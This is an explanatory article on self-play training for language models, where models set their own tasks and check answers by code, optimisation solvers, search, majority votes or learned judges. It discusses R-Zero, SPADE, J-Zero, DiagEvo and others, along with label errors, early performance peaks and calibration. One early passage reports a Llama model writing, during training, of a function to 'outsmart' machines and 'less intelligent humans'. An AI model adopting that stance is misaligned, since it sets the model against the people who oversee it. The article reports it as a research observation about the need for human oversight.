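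A correct answer doesn't show that the solver reasoned correctly or had to reason much. In one published induction task, the hidden program sorted a list, multiplied each number by a weight that depended on its position, and added up the results. The solver made arithmetic mistakes and decided that the given outputs were probably wrong. It still submitted a correct program, because the proposer's message had described the whole program.

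Some programs also contained variables that could reveal the answer. Performance fell when Zhao and colleagues removed these variables, so the researchers kept them. They suggest that a solver may still benefit from reasoning its way to an answer it can see.

Running the code also doesn't show whether a task is worth doing. In one abandoned variant, some new programs had to build on earlier ones, which should have made the tasks steadily harder. But the model often wrote programs that just returned the earlier program's result unchanged, so the new tasks were no harder. The main system didn't have this rule, and its programs became more complex and varied during training. However, when the researchers favoured recent tasks as examples for the proposer, they saw signs of collapse, so they chose to sample evenly from the whole buffer.

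Running the code also doesn't check what a model writes on the way to its answer. During training, the Llama model wrote a plan for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted" function meant to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and report that such passages appeared occasionally. Some of the wording may come from the proposer's instructions, which call for a challenging IQ test for a "test subject". The passage is a plan for a puzzle and doesn't show that the model would act against people. But the resulting program would have passed the filters if it ran properly, and the researchers concluded that self-set practice still needs human oversight.

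### Optimisation software as the check

In 2026, other groups applied the same idea to tasks that Python alone can't check. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to turn practical planning problems into mathematics. The proposer writes a short story about a decision, a formal version with an objective and constraints, and code to solve it. Optimisation software such as Gurobi then computes the best possible value for the formal version. The solver sees only the story and must write its own formal version and code. It earns the full reward if its version gives the same best value as the proposer's, to within 1%.

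The software guarantees the answer to the formal version, but it doesn't check whether that version matches the story. Suppose a bakery has 40 hours of oven time. A loaf takes one hour and earns £2, a cake takes two hours and earns £5, and the bakery must make at least 10 loaves. The best plan is 10 loaves and 15 cakes, which earns £95. If the proposer mistakenly writes "at most 10 loaves" in the formal version, the software correctly returns £100, from 20 cakes and no loaves. A solver that gave the right answer to the story, £95, would then lose marks.

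Jiang and colleagues discard problems that the solver never gets right, which should remove many of these errors. But the same model proposes and solves the problems, so it may misread the story the same way both times, and the faulty problem would then be kept.

After 15 rounds, the self-taught model, which has 8 billion weights, solved 90.3% of the test problems across six benchmarks. StepORLM, which learned from 50,000 examples produced by experts and a stronger model, solved 90.4%. The self-taught model did much worse on a set of complex problems, solving 58.6% compared with StepORLM's 77.5%.

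Training the proposer helped more here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Without that training, the average score on the six benchmarks fell from 81.6% to 75.1%. The proposer also has to write the formal version and the code, so training it gives the model extra practice at the solver's job. The drop therefore doesn't show that the proposer had learned to choose better problems.

### Search results as evidence

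*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues, 2026) applied self-set practice to questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia. The proposer starts from a document and writes both a question and its answer. It can search for further facts first, so a question may take up to four linked steps to answer. The proposer and solver are separate models that start from the same base model and take turns training.

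Search gives the proposer evidence, but its answer can still be wrong. In one example, the Wikipedia source text says that the businessman Robert Holmes à Court studied at the University of Auckland and Massey University, "where he graduated" in 1962. The proposer asked which university he graduated from and gave Massey as the answer. This is a natural reading, but the sentence is ambiguous and Wikipedia could be wrong. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards reduce wrong and ambiguous answers but don't eliminate them.

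Their difficulty reward has the same shape as in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. With five tries, one success earns 1, four successes earn 0.25, and none or five earn nothing. They also tried a reward that is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. After one round, the average score was 29.5% with this reward and 30.4% with the usual one. But the alternative did better on four of the seven benchmarks, and the difference in averages comes entirely from one benchmark, so it is still unclear which level of difficulty is best.

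The final model with 3 billion weights answered 32.6% of questions correctly on average, almost the same as the 32.7% for Search-R1, which trained on human questions. With 7 billion weights, it scored 37.2% and Search-R1 scored 38.4%. The 37.2% is the main reported result for the larger model and comes from the second round of training; in the third, its score fell to 36.0%. Picking the best round by its test score makes the result look slightly better than it should.

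### Environments that the model writes itself

In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious of these systems, the proposer is a model that writes whole environments as Python programs. These environments are games and simulated sets of tools. Each program contains the rules, keeps track of what has happened and awards the points. The solver acts in the environment, often over many turns.

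Running the code is a weaker check here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, because the model also writes the rule for success. A game could run without errors and still reward the wrong behaviour because of a mistake in its scoring. For the tool environments, Liu and colleagues also tested that each environment reset consistently, and had a language model check that every goal was achievable.

Their reward for the proposer comes closer to measuring learnability. For each environment, the proposer writes a hint that may explain the key idea but must not reveal the exact answer. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the difference between the average scores is the *hint-based regret*. In one game, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, a regret of 0.35. If a game is already easy or is impossible, the hint makes little difference and the regret is close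 to zero. The regret should also be close to zero for the True-or-False guessing task, because a hint wouldn't help the solver follow a calculation that is too long for it.

Hint-based regret measures how much a hint helps the solver, which may differ from how much the solver would learn through practice. It also makes up only 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on difficulty and is highest when the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time.

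With this method, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights raised its average on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. The same model reached 53.0 when it practised on a fixed set of human-designed environments. It reached 55.9 when Liu and colleagues replaced their reward with one for environments where the solver's score was far from its recent average. That is some evidence for their original reward, but the replacement could reward hopeless tasks as much as mastered ones, a flaw that the Absolute Zero Reasoner's formula doesn't have. The researchers also chose each version's checkpoint by its score on these same benchmarks, so the figures are probably a little high.

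SPADE starts without human-written tasks, but it draws on human writing for ideas. The proposer reads documents from a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science texts before it designs a game. When the researchers removed the documents, the average fell to 53.5, and at one point the proposer set the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Dr. Zero also depends on documents. Without one to start from, its average after the first round was 24.5% instead of 30.4%.

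## R-Zero: self-set questions checked only by the model's own votes

The Absolute Zero Reasoner checks its answers by running code, but many questions have answers that no program can check. In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had language models practise mathematics without any outside check. The model sets its own questions, and the answer it gives most often to each question counts as correct.

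The "zero" in R-Zero means that it starts without human-written questions or answers. It still has a pretrained model and a prompt asking for a competition problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The researchers also chose the rules on difficulty and repetition.

### One round of practice

R-Zero starts with two copies of the same base model. One becomes the proposer and the other the solver. They take turns training, and each model's weights stay fixed while the other trains.

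The proposer trains first. It writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p − 1/2|

The proposer gets the highest reward for questions that split the solver's answers. The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree (p = 0.5), 0.5 when p = 0.75, and 0 when every answer is the same (p = 1).

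The system also penalizes repetition. It groups questions with similar wording and reduces each question's reward by the fraction of the batch in its group. If 32 of 128 questions are near-copies of each other, each loses 0.25.

The proposer then writes 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each ten times. R-Zero keeps a question only if three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The solver trains on these questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise. The next round begins with the updated solver, and the main results come from three rounds.

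Huang and colleagues justify the 50% target with a mathematical bound. The solver's distance from the best possible solver is at least proportional to p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5. The best possible solver here is the one that earns the most reward, and solvers earn reward by matching the majority vote. The bound therefore describes how far the solver can still move towards the majority answer, whether or not that answer is right.

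### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the proposer generates this question: "A shop raises a price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%. By what percentage is the final price lower than the original?" The correct answer is 4, because 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The solver answers 0 seven times and 4 three times, so 0 becomes the pseudo-label. With p = 0.7, the proposer receives a reward of 0.6 and the question passes the filter.

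In training, the solver makes five new attempts. Suppose four give 0 and one gives the correct answer, 4. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each wrong answer scores +0.5 and the correct one scores −2. Training makes the mistake more likely and pushes hardest against the only correct attempt. If the solver later answers 0 nine times out of ten, the filter will discard similar questions as too easy, and the mistake will stay.

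*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such labels are wrong when models set themselves questions about images. Human raters checked the labels for 500 questions and found 24% of the majority-vote labels wrong. When a model acted as judge instead, 18% were wrong. In the paper's own method, the model lists what is in each image, and fixed programs use that list to write questions and compute the answers. About 6% of those answers were wrong. But the method needs question templates written by people, and it discarded 24% of the questions, compared with 8% for voting.

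### How much the models improved

Huang and colleagues report that R-Zero raised the scores of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion weights, by 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning. The second figure is misleading. The underlying scores, given in *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), show that the "general" average included mathematics as one of its four parts. The average also used a base-model score of 37.38 on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, but the main results in R-Zero's final version list that score as 50.58. The final version's results imply gains of 7.36 points in mathematics and 4.81 in general reasoning.

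The table gives those final results. OctoThinker is a family of models built from Llama. The middle column in each group shows the solver's results after it practised on questions from a proposer that had not been trained.

| Base model | Maths: before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero | General: before | Untrained proposer | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.57 | 45.01 | 49.93 | 26.34 | 28.52 | 31.15 |
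| Qwen3-8B | 48.64 | 52.10 | 53.72 | 31.98 | 31.29 | 34.50 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.51 | 29.32 | 7.47 | 10.04 | 11.12 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 36.98 | 38.52 | 11.70 | 21.30 | 23.00 |

Every model improved, but the OctoThinker models gained less than 3 points in mathematics. Training the proposer accounted for about two-thirds of the mathematics gain on Qwen3-4B and about one-third on Qwen3-8B. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B and measured a smaller mathematics gain of 4.05 points.

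Training on human-labelled questions took Qwen3-4B to averages of 50.6 in mathematics and 32.1 in general reasoning, and R-Zero did almost as well. A model trained with R-Zero and then on labelled questions scored 2.35 points higher than one trained only on labelled questions.

In ablations, removing the repetition penalty lowered the mathematics score more, while removing the filter lowered the general reasoning score more. The full method scored 49.07 in mathematics and 31.15 in general reasoning. Without the repetition penalty, the scores fell to 45.76 and 28.73. Without the filter, mathematics fell to 47.35 and general reasoning to 26.69, barely above the base model. The filter removes questions on which the solver's answers are scattered, many of which are probably ambiguous or impossible.

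### Worse labels and an early peak

Huang and colleagues checked the labels on 200 questions from each round against answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they treated as correct. They also had Google's Gemini judge the labels in a separate check that ran for a fourth round.

| Round | Best solver, one attempt (GPT-4o as reference) | Majority vote (GPT-4o as reference) | Majority vote (Gemini as reference) |
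|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 53.5% | 69.0% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 63.0% | 48.8% |
| 4 | – | – | 42.2% |

The two references disagree by up to 14 points, so the exact accuracy is uncertain, but both show a steep fall. One cause is that the questions became harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. The reward also steers the proposer towards questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and a vote is least reliable on those.

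Performance soon fell too. Qwen3-4B's mathematics score peaked at 49.12 after the third round and dropped to 46.52 after the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after the first round. Li and colleagues found that R-Zero typically levelled off or declined after three rounds, falling back towards the base model's performance. In the rerun by Chu and colleagues, performance peaked after two rounds. Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), and performance peaked at round 4, plateaued, then declined from round 9. The timing depends on the set-up, but none of these studies got lasting improvement from the original method.

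Huang and colleagues doubt that incorrect labels are the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model began to decline with labels that were 71% correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with labels that were 49% correct. This rules out a single accuracy threshold for all models, but incorrect labels could still be the main cause, since a small model may tolerate fewer errors.

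Li and colleagues blame a loss of variety that the repetition penalty misses. The penalty compares only the wording of questions in the same batch, so the proposer can reuse ideas from earlier rounds or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same method. Both kinds of repetition rose during training, even though the penalty fell.

R-Diverse, a version of R-Zero, stores past questions and translates each new one into a short program with neutral variable names, so that it can compare solution methods. Its mathematics score kept rising, from 50.68 after three rounds to 52.59 after five, while its general reasoning score stayed flat at about 31.4. R-Diverse also mixes old questions into the solver's practice, so the improvement may not come entirely from the better measure of variety. It relies on a separate coding model to write the programs.

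### The argument that a closed loop adds no information

Some researchers suspect a deeper reason for the early peak, which is that a model practising alone has nothing new to learn from. The argument runs as follows:

1. The model's weights, a fixed prompt, fixed rules and random sampling produce every question, answer and label.
2. A fixed computation cannot increase information. In information theory, H(f(X)) ≤ H(X), where H measures the uncertainty in some data X, and f is any fixed computation on it. Random sampling adds only noise, which carries no facts about mathematics.
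3. The practice material therefore contains no information about mathematics that the weights lacked.
4. A model can learn only what its practice material contains, so R-Zero cannot teach it anything new.

The first premise is true of R-Zero, apart from the small amount of information in the prompt and rules. The second premise is a theorem. The flaw is in the last step, which treats everything that follows from the weights as something the model already knows.

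*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to show what goes wrong. The rules of a game and the learning algorithm are short, and together they determine what self-play can produce. By the classical measures, the trained network has therefore gained almost no information. Yet it plays at a superhuman level, which nobody could do from reading the rules alone. The theorem describes an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out every consequence of the rules at once. A real learner has to compute those consequences, and the results can be new to it.

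R-Zero's vote does some of this computing. On the first round's questions, the vote over ten attempts was right 79% of the time, while the best solver was right on 61% of single attempts. The vote's lead shrank from 18 points in the first round to 15.5 in the second and 12.5 in the third, so the solver had less to gain from copying it.

R-Zero's voting is also a weaker source of knowledge than self-play in Go. The rules of Go determine the winner of every finished game, however weak the players are, whereas R-Zero's labels are only as accurate as the solver's votes. Much of the gain from training on the majority answer is probably elicitation, because the solver already gives that answer fairly often.

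### What a limited learner can still learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues develop this reply in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They accept that a closed loop creates no information in the classical sense, but argue that computation can turn what looks like noise to a limited learner into patterns the learner can use.

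They call those patterns learnable information. Imagine three long lists of numbers. The first repeats 1, 2, 1, 2, so a reader soon has nothing left to learn from it. The second comes from dice rolls, and studying it doesn't make the next number easier to predict. The third follows a complicated rule that the reader can gradually work out. Only the third has much learnable information. The amount also depends on the reader, because a list looks random to someone who can't discover its rule.

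To estimate the learnable information in the data, the researchers train a model on it and record how surprising each item is when the model first processes it and again after training. They measure surprise in bits. An item the model gave a 1 in 8 chance has a surprise of 3 bits, and one it gave a 1 in 2 chance has a surprise of 1 bit. Suppose three items measure 10, 7 and 4 bits at first and 3 bits each after training. The learnable information is the total drop, 7 + 4 + 1 = 12 bits. For dice rolls, the surprise should stay the same, so the total should be close to zero.

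Liu and colleagues applied this measure to the Absolute Zero Reasoner's coding tasks. Induction tasks, where the solver must write the program, contained much more learnable information than the other two types. Stronger proposers also wrote tasks with more learnable information. As the solver grew, the amount rose and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to larger models memorising the tasks instead of finding patterns.

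They then trained a model with 3 billion weights on its own tasks for nine rounds. On abduction tasks, where the solver looks for an input that gives a known output, its average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94. Over the same rounds, learnable information began at about 49,000 bits, jumped to more than 160,000 in some later rounds, and ended at about 49,000 again. A rising reward can therefore be a poor sign that the model can still learn from the practice.

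However, the measurements look unstable. On induction tasks, they switched between about 76,000 and 460,000 bits, with nothing in between. The method takes its estimate from whichever pass through the data gives the shortest overall description, so a small change in the data could shift which pass is used and change the estimate sharply. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that few people have tested the measure and that learnable patterns need not be useful.

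Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure on R-Zero. They trained a small language model on one round's questions and answers, then checked how much harder the next round's were to predict. The difference fell to zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. This fits the idea that the proposer had run out of new material, and researchers could use the measure to decide when to stop. But it measures novelty, so a round of random nonsense would also score highly.

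### Three proposed conditions for lasting progress

Liu and colleagues argue that lasting progress needs three things. The first is asymmetry between the roles, meaning that setting and checking a task must be easier than solving it. For example, a proposer can multiply two large primes and ask the solver to factor the product, which is hard even though the proposer already knows the answer. As the solver improves, the proposer and verifier must improve too, or the tasks will become trivial.

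R-Zero has little asymmetry of this kind because its labels come from the solver. It has even less when a single model plays both roles. Huang and colleagues tested this setup, using Gemini to check the labels, and found that 63% of the first round's labels were correct, compared with 71% for two separate models. The single model's mathematics score peaked after one round.

The second condition is growing capacity, through more weights or longer reasoning, so that the solver can learn more complex patterns. The third is outside information, such as documents the system seeks out to address its own failures. This would connect self-set practice with practice aimed at diagnosed weaknesses.

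Access to documents has not been enough so far to keep a loop improving. Dr. Zero can search Wikipedia, yet Yue and colleagues found that its solvers came close to their best performance within about 50 training steps and gained little or nothing after the second round. *π-Play* (2026) adds a teacher with extra information to the same kind of search practice. It did better than Dr. Zero in every round, but its progress also levelled off after the second. These results don't refute Liu and colleagues' third condition, which also requires the system to change what it looks for as it improves.

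### G-Zero: the effect of a hint

Voting works only when answers can match exactly, so R-Zero can't practise tasks such as writing a letter or giving advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, replaced the vote with a signal that needs no correct answer. The proposer writes a request and a hint. The solver first answers without the hint, and the system then calculates how much less likely that same answer would have been if the solver had seen the hint. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the signal is

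δ = (1/T) Σ [log P(token | request) − log P(token | request, hint)]

If the hint halves the probability of every token, δ is log 2, or about 0.69. If the hint contains nothing useful to the solver, δ should be close to zero. The proposer's reward is δ minus penalties for long hints and repeated requests.

The solver then sees the hint and writes a second answer. Training makes this answer more likely and the original less likely when the request doesn't include the hint, so the solver has to learn to do without it. The researchers train only on the half of the pairs with the lowest δ, because hints in the other half may give the answer away or change it too drastically.

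G-Zero's weakness is that δ measures how much a hint changes the answer, not whether the hint improves it. A misleading hint can also make the original answer unlikely, and the solver would then learn to prefer a worse answer. The paper's mathematical guarantee applies only if hinted answers are usually better.

The gains were small. Over two rounds, the average across seven measures of chat, instruction-following and mathematics rose from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for a Llama model. R-Zero lowered both averages, to 32.59 and 40.89, mainly because the models became worse at following instructions. However, R-Zero improved instruction-following on Qwen3-8B-Base in the rerun by Chu and colleagues, so it is unclear whether this loss is typical.

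Two rounds are too few to show whether hints prevent the early peak. When Chu and colleagues ran G-Zero for more rounds, it peaked at the second, as R-Zero did.

### J-Zero: a judge that also learns

J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, uses a third model as the verifier. This judge scores each of the solver's answers, which lets the system practise both mathematics and open-ended writing. Higher scores raise the solver's reward and lower the proposer's.

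A fixed judge can teach the solver only the differences that it can detect, so J-Zero trains the judge too. If the judge learned from its own scores, it could reinforce its own mistakes. Instead, it learns from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

- The solver's answer should beat the proposer's answer to the same question, because only the solver has practised answering.
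- An answer that the system builds from several easier sub-questions should beat the solver's answer in one go.

The researchers checked these assumptions with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model that took no part in the training. It preferred the solver's answer in 88% of the first kind of pair in round 1 and about 66% later. The second assumption was mostly false at first. Claude preferred the built-up answer in only 21% of pairs in round 1. That share didn't pass half until round 4, and it later reached 70% to 80%. In the early rounds, the judge therefore learned from many pairs with the wrong answer marked as better.

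Even so, Qwen3-4B improved through all ten rounds. Its average rose from 44.91 to 54.38 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.58 to 20.81 on open-ended tasks. With a frozen judge, progress stopped after about three rounds, and the final averages were 52.72 and 16.37. The frozen-judge run is a good control for the judge's training, and it supports the claim that the verifier has to improve along with the solver.

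It also shows that most of the gain did not depend on that training. The frozen judge alone produced 82% of the improvement on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. The judge was Skywork-Reward-V2, a model already trained to rate answers using a large collection of preferences that people and AI had curated together. J-Zero's "zero data" therefore means that nobody supplied questions or answers for the loop, but the judge's earlier training still contributed a good deal of outside knowledge.

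Chu and colleagues also used the test scores to decide when to stop and which version to keep, so the test wasn't truly held out. On a Llama model with 3 billion weights, J-Zero added only 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones.

J-Zero meets the first of the three conditions much better than R-Zero does. It doesn't meet the second, because its solver's number of weights and limit on answer length stayed fixed. It meets the third only through the judge's earlier training, since no new documents entered the loop. J-Zero improved for ten rounds, which suggests that a loop can go well past R-Zero's peak without added capacity or a continuing supply of outside information, although either might become necessary in a longer run.

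## Diagnosis-guided practice: finding out what the model does not know

R-Zero and its successors choose questions mainly by difficulty, which they estimate from how much the solver's answers disagree. Disagreement shows that the solver struggles with a question, but not why. A model that doesn't check its solutions may fail one question about logarithms and another about square roots, but the two difficulty scores don't show that the failures share a cause. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds a step that looks for the shared cause and then requests new questions about it.

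DiagEvo keeps R-Zero's proposer, solver, majority vote and proposer reward, and it practises only mathematics. It adds a separate model, called a diagnostician, that reads failed attempts to find their causes, and a memory that stores those causes. By default the diagnostician is a small Qwen3 model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

### From a failed attempt to a new question

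In the first round the memory is empty, so the proposer writes questions without guidance from it. The solver answers each question 12 times. DiagEvo keeps a question only if 25% to 75% of the answers match the pseudo-label and the pseudo-label has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up. For example, it keeps a question if the top two answers get 5 and 3 votes, but not if they get 5 and 4, because a fresh set of answers could easily reverse the result.

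The solver then makes eight new attempts at each question, and training favours those that match the pseudo-label. The diagnostician compares each failed attempt with an earlier one that matched. It looks for the first step where the two differ and describes the weakness in 10 to 20 words, leaving out the question's numbers.

In one published case, two attempts to solve log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3 both reached x = 3 ± 2√3, but only one included the condition that x must be greater than 5, which rules out the smaller solution. The diagnostician attributed the error to not checking solutions against the original restrictions.

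A new cause starts as "active", and the memory counts the failures it explains. From the second round on, some of the proposer's prompts name an active cause, and causes with more failures come up more often. The remaining prompts leave the subject open. Their share is

ε = 1 / (1 + 2F/F₁)

where F is the current number of failures under active causes and F₁ is the number after the first round. A third of the second round's prompts are therefore open. If F later falls to half of F₁, the share rises to a half.

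A cause becomes "mastered" when, on average, at least 70% of the solver's answers to a question about it agree. The proposer then stops targeting it directly but can still combine it with an active cause in one question. In the published case, a later question was to find the sum of the solutions to √(x + 6) = x. An earlier version of the solver accepted both 3 and −2 and answered 1. A later version put both numbers back into the equation, rejected −2 and answered 3. Average agreement for this cause rose from 48.2% to 65.6% and then 75.0%, so the memory marked it as mastered. But each round uses new questions, so agreement can also rise if the proposer happens to write easier ones.

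### How much diagnosis adds

The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on five mathematics tests and four general reasoning tests. R-Zero's own paper used a different mix of tests, so its scores are not comparable with these. R-Few, SPICE and DARC are related methods that use outside help. R-Few uses some human examples, and the other two draw on documents.

| Version | What guides the questions | Maths | General |
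|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 63.4 | 33.2 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner | Difficulty | 66.4 | 35.9 |
| R-Zero | Difficulty | 67.8 | 36.2 |
| SPICE | Documents and difficulty | 67.9 | 36.5 |
| R-Few | Human examples | 69.7 | 36.9 |
| DARC | Documents and set difficulty levels | 71.1 | 37.8 |
| DiagEvo without diagnosis | Difficulty | 69.5 | 37.2 |
| DiagEvo with targeted questions only | Diagnosis | 70.1 | 37.6 |
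| Full DiagEvo | Diagnosis and open prompts | 72.3 | 38.8 |

The control version of DiagEvo has the same proposer reward and vote filter, but no diagnosed weaknesses in its prompts. Adding diagnosis raised scores by 2.8 points in mathematics and 1.6 in general reasoning. The control, which chose practice by difficulty alone, had already gained 6.1 and 4.0 points over the base model, so diagnosis supplied about 30% of the total gain. DiagEvo's 4.5-point lead over R-Zero in mathematics overstates the effect of diagnosis, because the control also leads R-Zero by 1.7 points.

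Diagnosis delayed the decline that affects R-Zero but did not prevent it. Without diagnosis, the mathematics score peaked in round 3 and fell to 68.0 by round 7, whereas with diagnosis it peaked in round 5 and fell to 71.4.

The reason diagnosis helped is less clear. A prompt that names a weakness also gives the proposer a fresh subject, which might be useful even if the solver didn't have that weakness. The average question grew from 46 words to 169 without diagnosis, but settled at around 73 with it. Naming weaknesses drawn from another model's failures could separate the two explanations, but Wei and colleagues did not run that control. They did try combining active causes with mastered ones from unrelated skills, which lowered the mathematics score by only 1.0 point. Training the proposer mattered more than diagnosis, since freezing it reduced the score by 3.8 points.

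The diagnostician is an outside model, so it could also have brought in knowledge that the solver lacked. This doesn't seem to be the main source of the gain, because a diagnostician almost 60 times larger raised the mathematics average by only 1.0 point more. DiagEvo's zero start means that it practises without human questions or documents, but the researchers still used 600 human-labelled questions to tune the settings and choose the best version from each run.

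### Four signals of a gap

DiagEvo finds its failures by checking where repeated answers disagree. A system could instead use observed errors, the model's stated confidence, or recent learning progress. The booking library from the first section, where a meeting after a 9:00–10:00 booking must start at 10:01, shows how these signals differ.

Suppose a solver tries each of four requests ten times, practises them, and then tries each one ten more times. Tests that run the library count the errors.

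| Request | Type of problem | Errors before | Votes for the top answer | Stated confidence | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one week of a repeating booking | Learnable gap | 6 | 4 | 60% | 3 |
| Book the first free slot after a 9:00–10:00 meeting | Consistent false belief | 10 | 10 | 95% | 10 |
| On a Wednesday, book a room for "next Friday" | Ambiguous question | 5 | 5 | 80% | 1 |
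| Predict the random code of the next booking | Impossible to learn | 10 | 1 | 5% | 10 |

Of the four signals, only observed errors reveal the false belief about 10:00, but they require a check from outside the model. They also can't distinguish that belief from the random code, since both produce ten errors. The five errors on "next Friday" occur because the test accepts only one of two reasonable dates.

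Looking for disagreement among the model's answers requires no outside check, and it finds the repeating booking, but it also flags the Friday request and the random code. DiagEvo's filter would rightly discard both, because the two Fridays get equal votes and no guess at the code gets a quarter of the votes. But the filter would also discard the 10:00 question as too easy, because all ten answers match.

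Stated confidence misses the 10:00 question for a similar reason. The solver is 95% sure of its answer but wrong every time. Its 5% confidence about the random code is accurate, but practice won't raise it.

Learning progress is how much a learner's errors have recently fallen. In 1991, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that a curious machine should earn reward when its predictions improve. If it were rewarded for surprise alone, it would be drawn to random noise, which stays surprising. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner, 2007) tested a version of this idea with a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot tended to choose activities where its predictions were improving fastest, and moved on when the improvement stopped. Researchers call this intrinsic motivation because the reward comes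 from the robot's own learning rather than from an outside task.

In the booking example, a system that selects tasks by learning progress would choose the repeating booking and skip the random code. It would also choose the Friday request, though there the solver has learned only which date the test expects. The solver makes no progress on the 10:00 question because its false belief makes every attempt fail. Reinforcement learning therefore has no successes to reinforce, and the system can't distinguish this question from the random code. It could tell them apart by giving the solver the library's documentation and testing again, much as SPADE tests its solver with and without a hint. The documentation would correct the belief about 10:00 but wouldn't help with the code.

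Measuring progress is also slow and noisy. If a model makes six errors in ten tries before practice and four in ten after, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

### How well current models recognise their own ignorance

If a model's stated confidence were reliable, it would be the easiest of these signals to use. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. A simpler requirement is that it decline to answer when it doesn't know.

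Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall from an independent evaluation firm, measures this with a "hallucination rate":

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, which also include those it declines or answers only in part. In fall 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% in September for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, but on an earlier set of questions, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. If two models each fail to answer 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 51% gives 204 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4% gives 16.

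A model can know a great deal and still be a poor judge of what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that in April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on an earlier version of the test, at 57%, but also a hallucination rate of 86%. These figures imply that it gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions. The hallucination rate can also fall quickly. Artificial Analysis reports that it fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

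A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model that declined every question would also have a rate of 0%. Artificial Analysis therefore also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, despite a hallucination rate of 11%. Gemini 4 Argon was not in the top three.

If a system asked GPT-6 Astra what it didn't know, it would probably miss about half of the facts the model lacked. With Gemini 4 Argon it would miss far fewer, though it might also list facts that the model knew but was too cautious to give. The test covers only factual recall, so it doesn't measure how well either model would recognise that it can't use a new programming library.

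Models guess partly because of how developers grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) points out that a test with no penalty for wrong answers gives models an incentive to attempt everything. Self-set practice can have the same effect. DiagEvo's solver gets −1 for any answer that doesn't match the pseudo-label, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong guess, and only a guess can score +1.

### Starting from what a task requires

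All four signals depend on which questions the solver happens to try. Another approach is to start with a job, list the skills it needs, and compare them with the skills the system already has.

*BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies which skills a two-armed laboratory robot lacks for a written protocol. It turns the protocol into an ordered list of operations, each with its objects and required outcome. After a person reviews the list, a planner matches it to a library of tested skills and looks for combinations of skills that could cover the unmatched operations. If gaps remain, the system builds a new skill from its existing tools or asks a person to demonstrate the movement. A new skill must succeed in at least 60% of practice trials before BioAgent tests it within the whole protocol.

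The first protocol, which prepared a plate for growing cells, needed 20 skills, and the library was empty. The second, which washed such a plate, needed 24. For this one, BioAgent reused 17 skills unchanged, revised 2 and learned 5 new ones. The planner had flagged exactly these seven gaps, and a reference check confirmed all of them. A system that only compared names would have missed the two skills that needed revision, because the library already held skills for those operations.

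Human teaching time fell from 360 minutes for the first protocol to 114 for the second. Each skill in the first took 18 minutes on average, and each new or revised skill in the second took about 16, so nearly all the saving came from having fewer skills to teach. Zhang and colleagues did not teach the second protocol from an empty library, which would have measured the saving directly.

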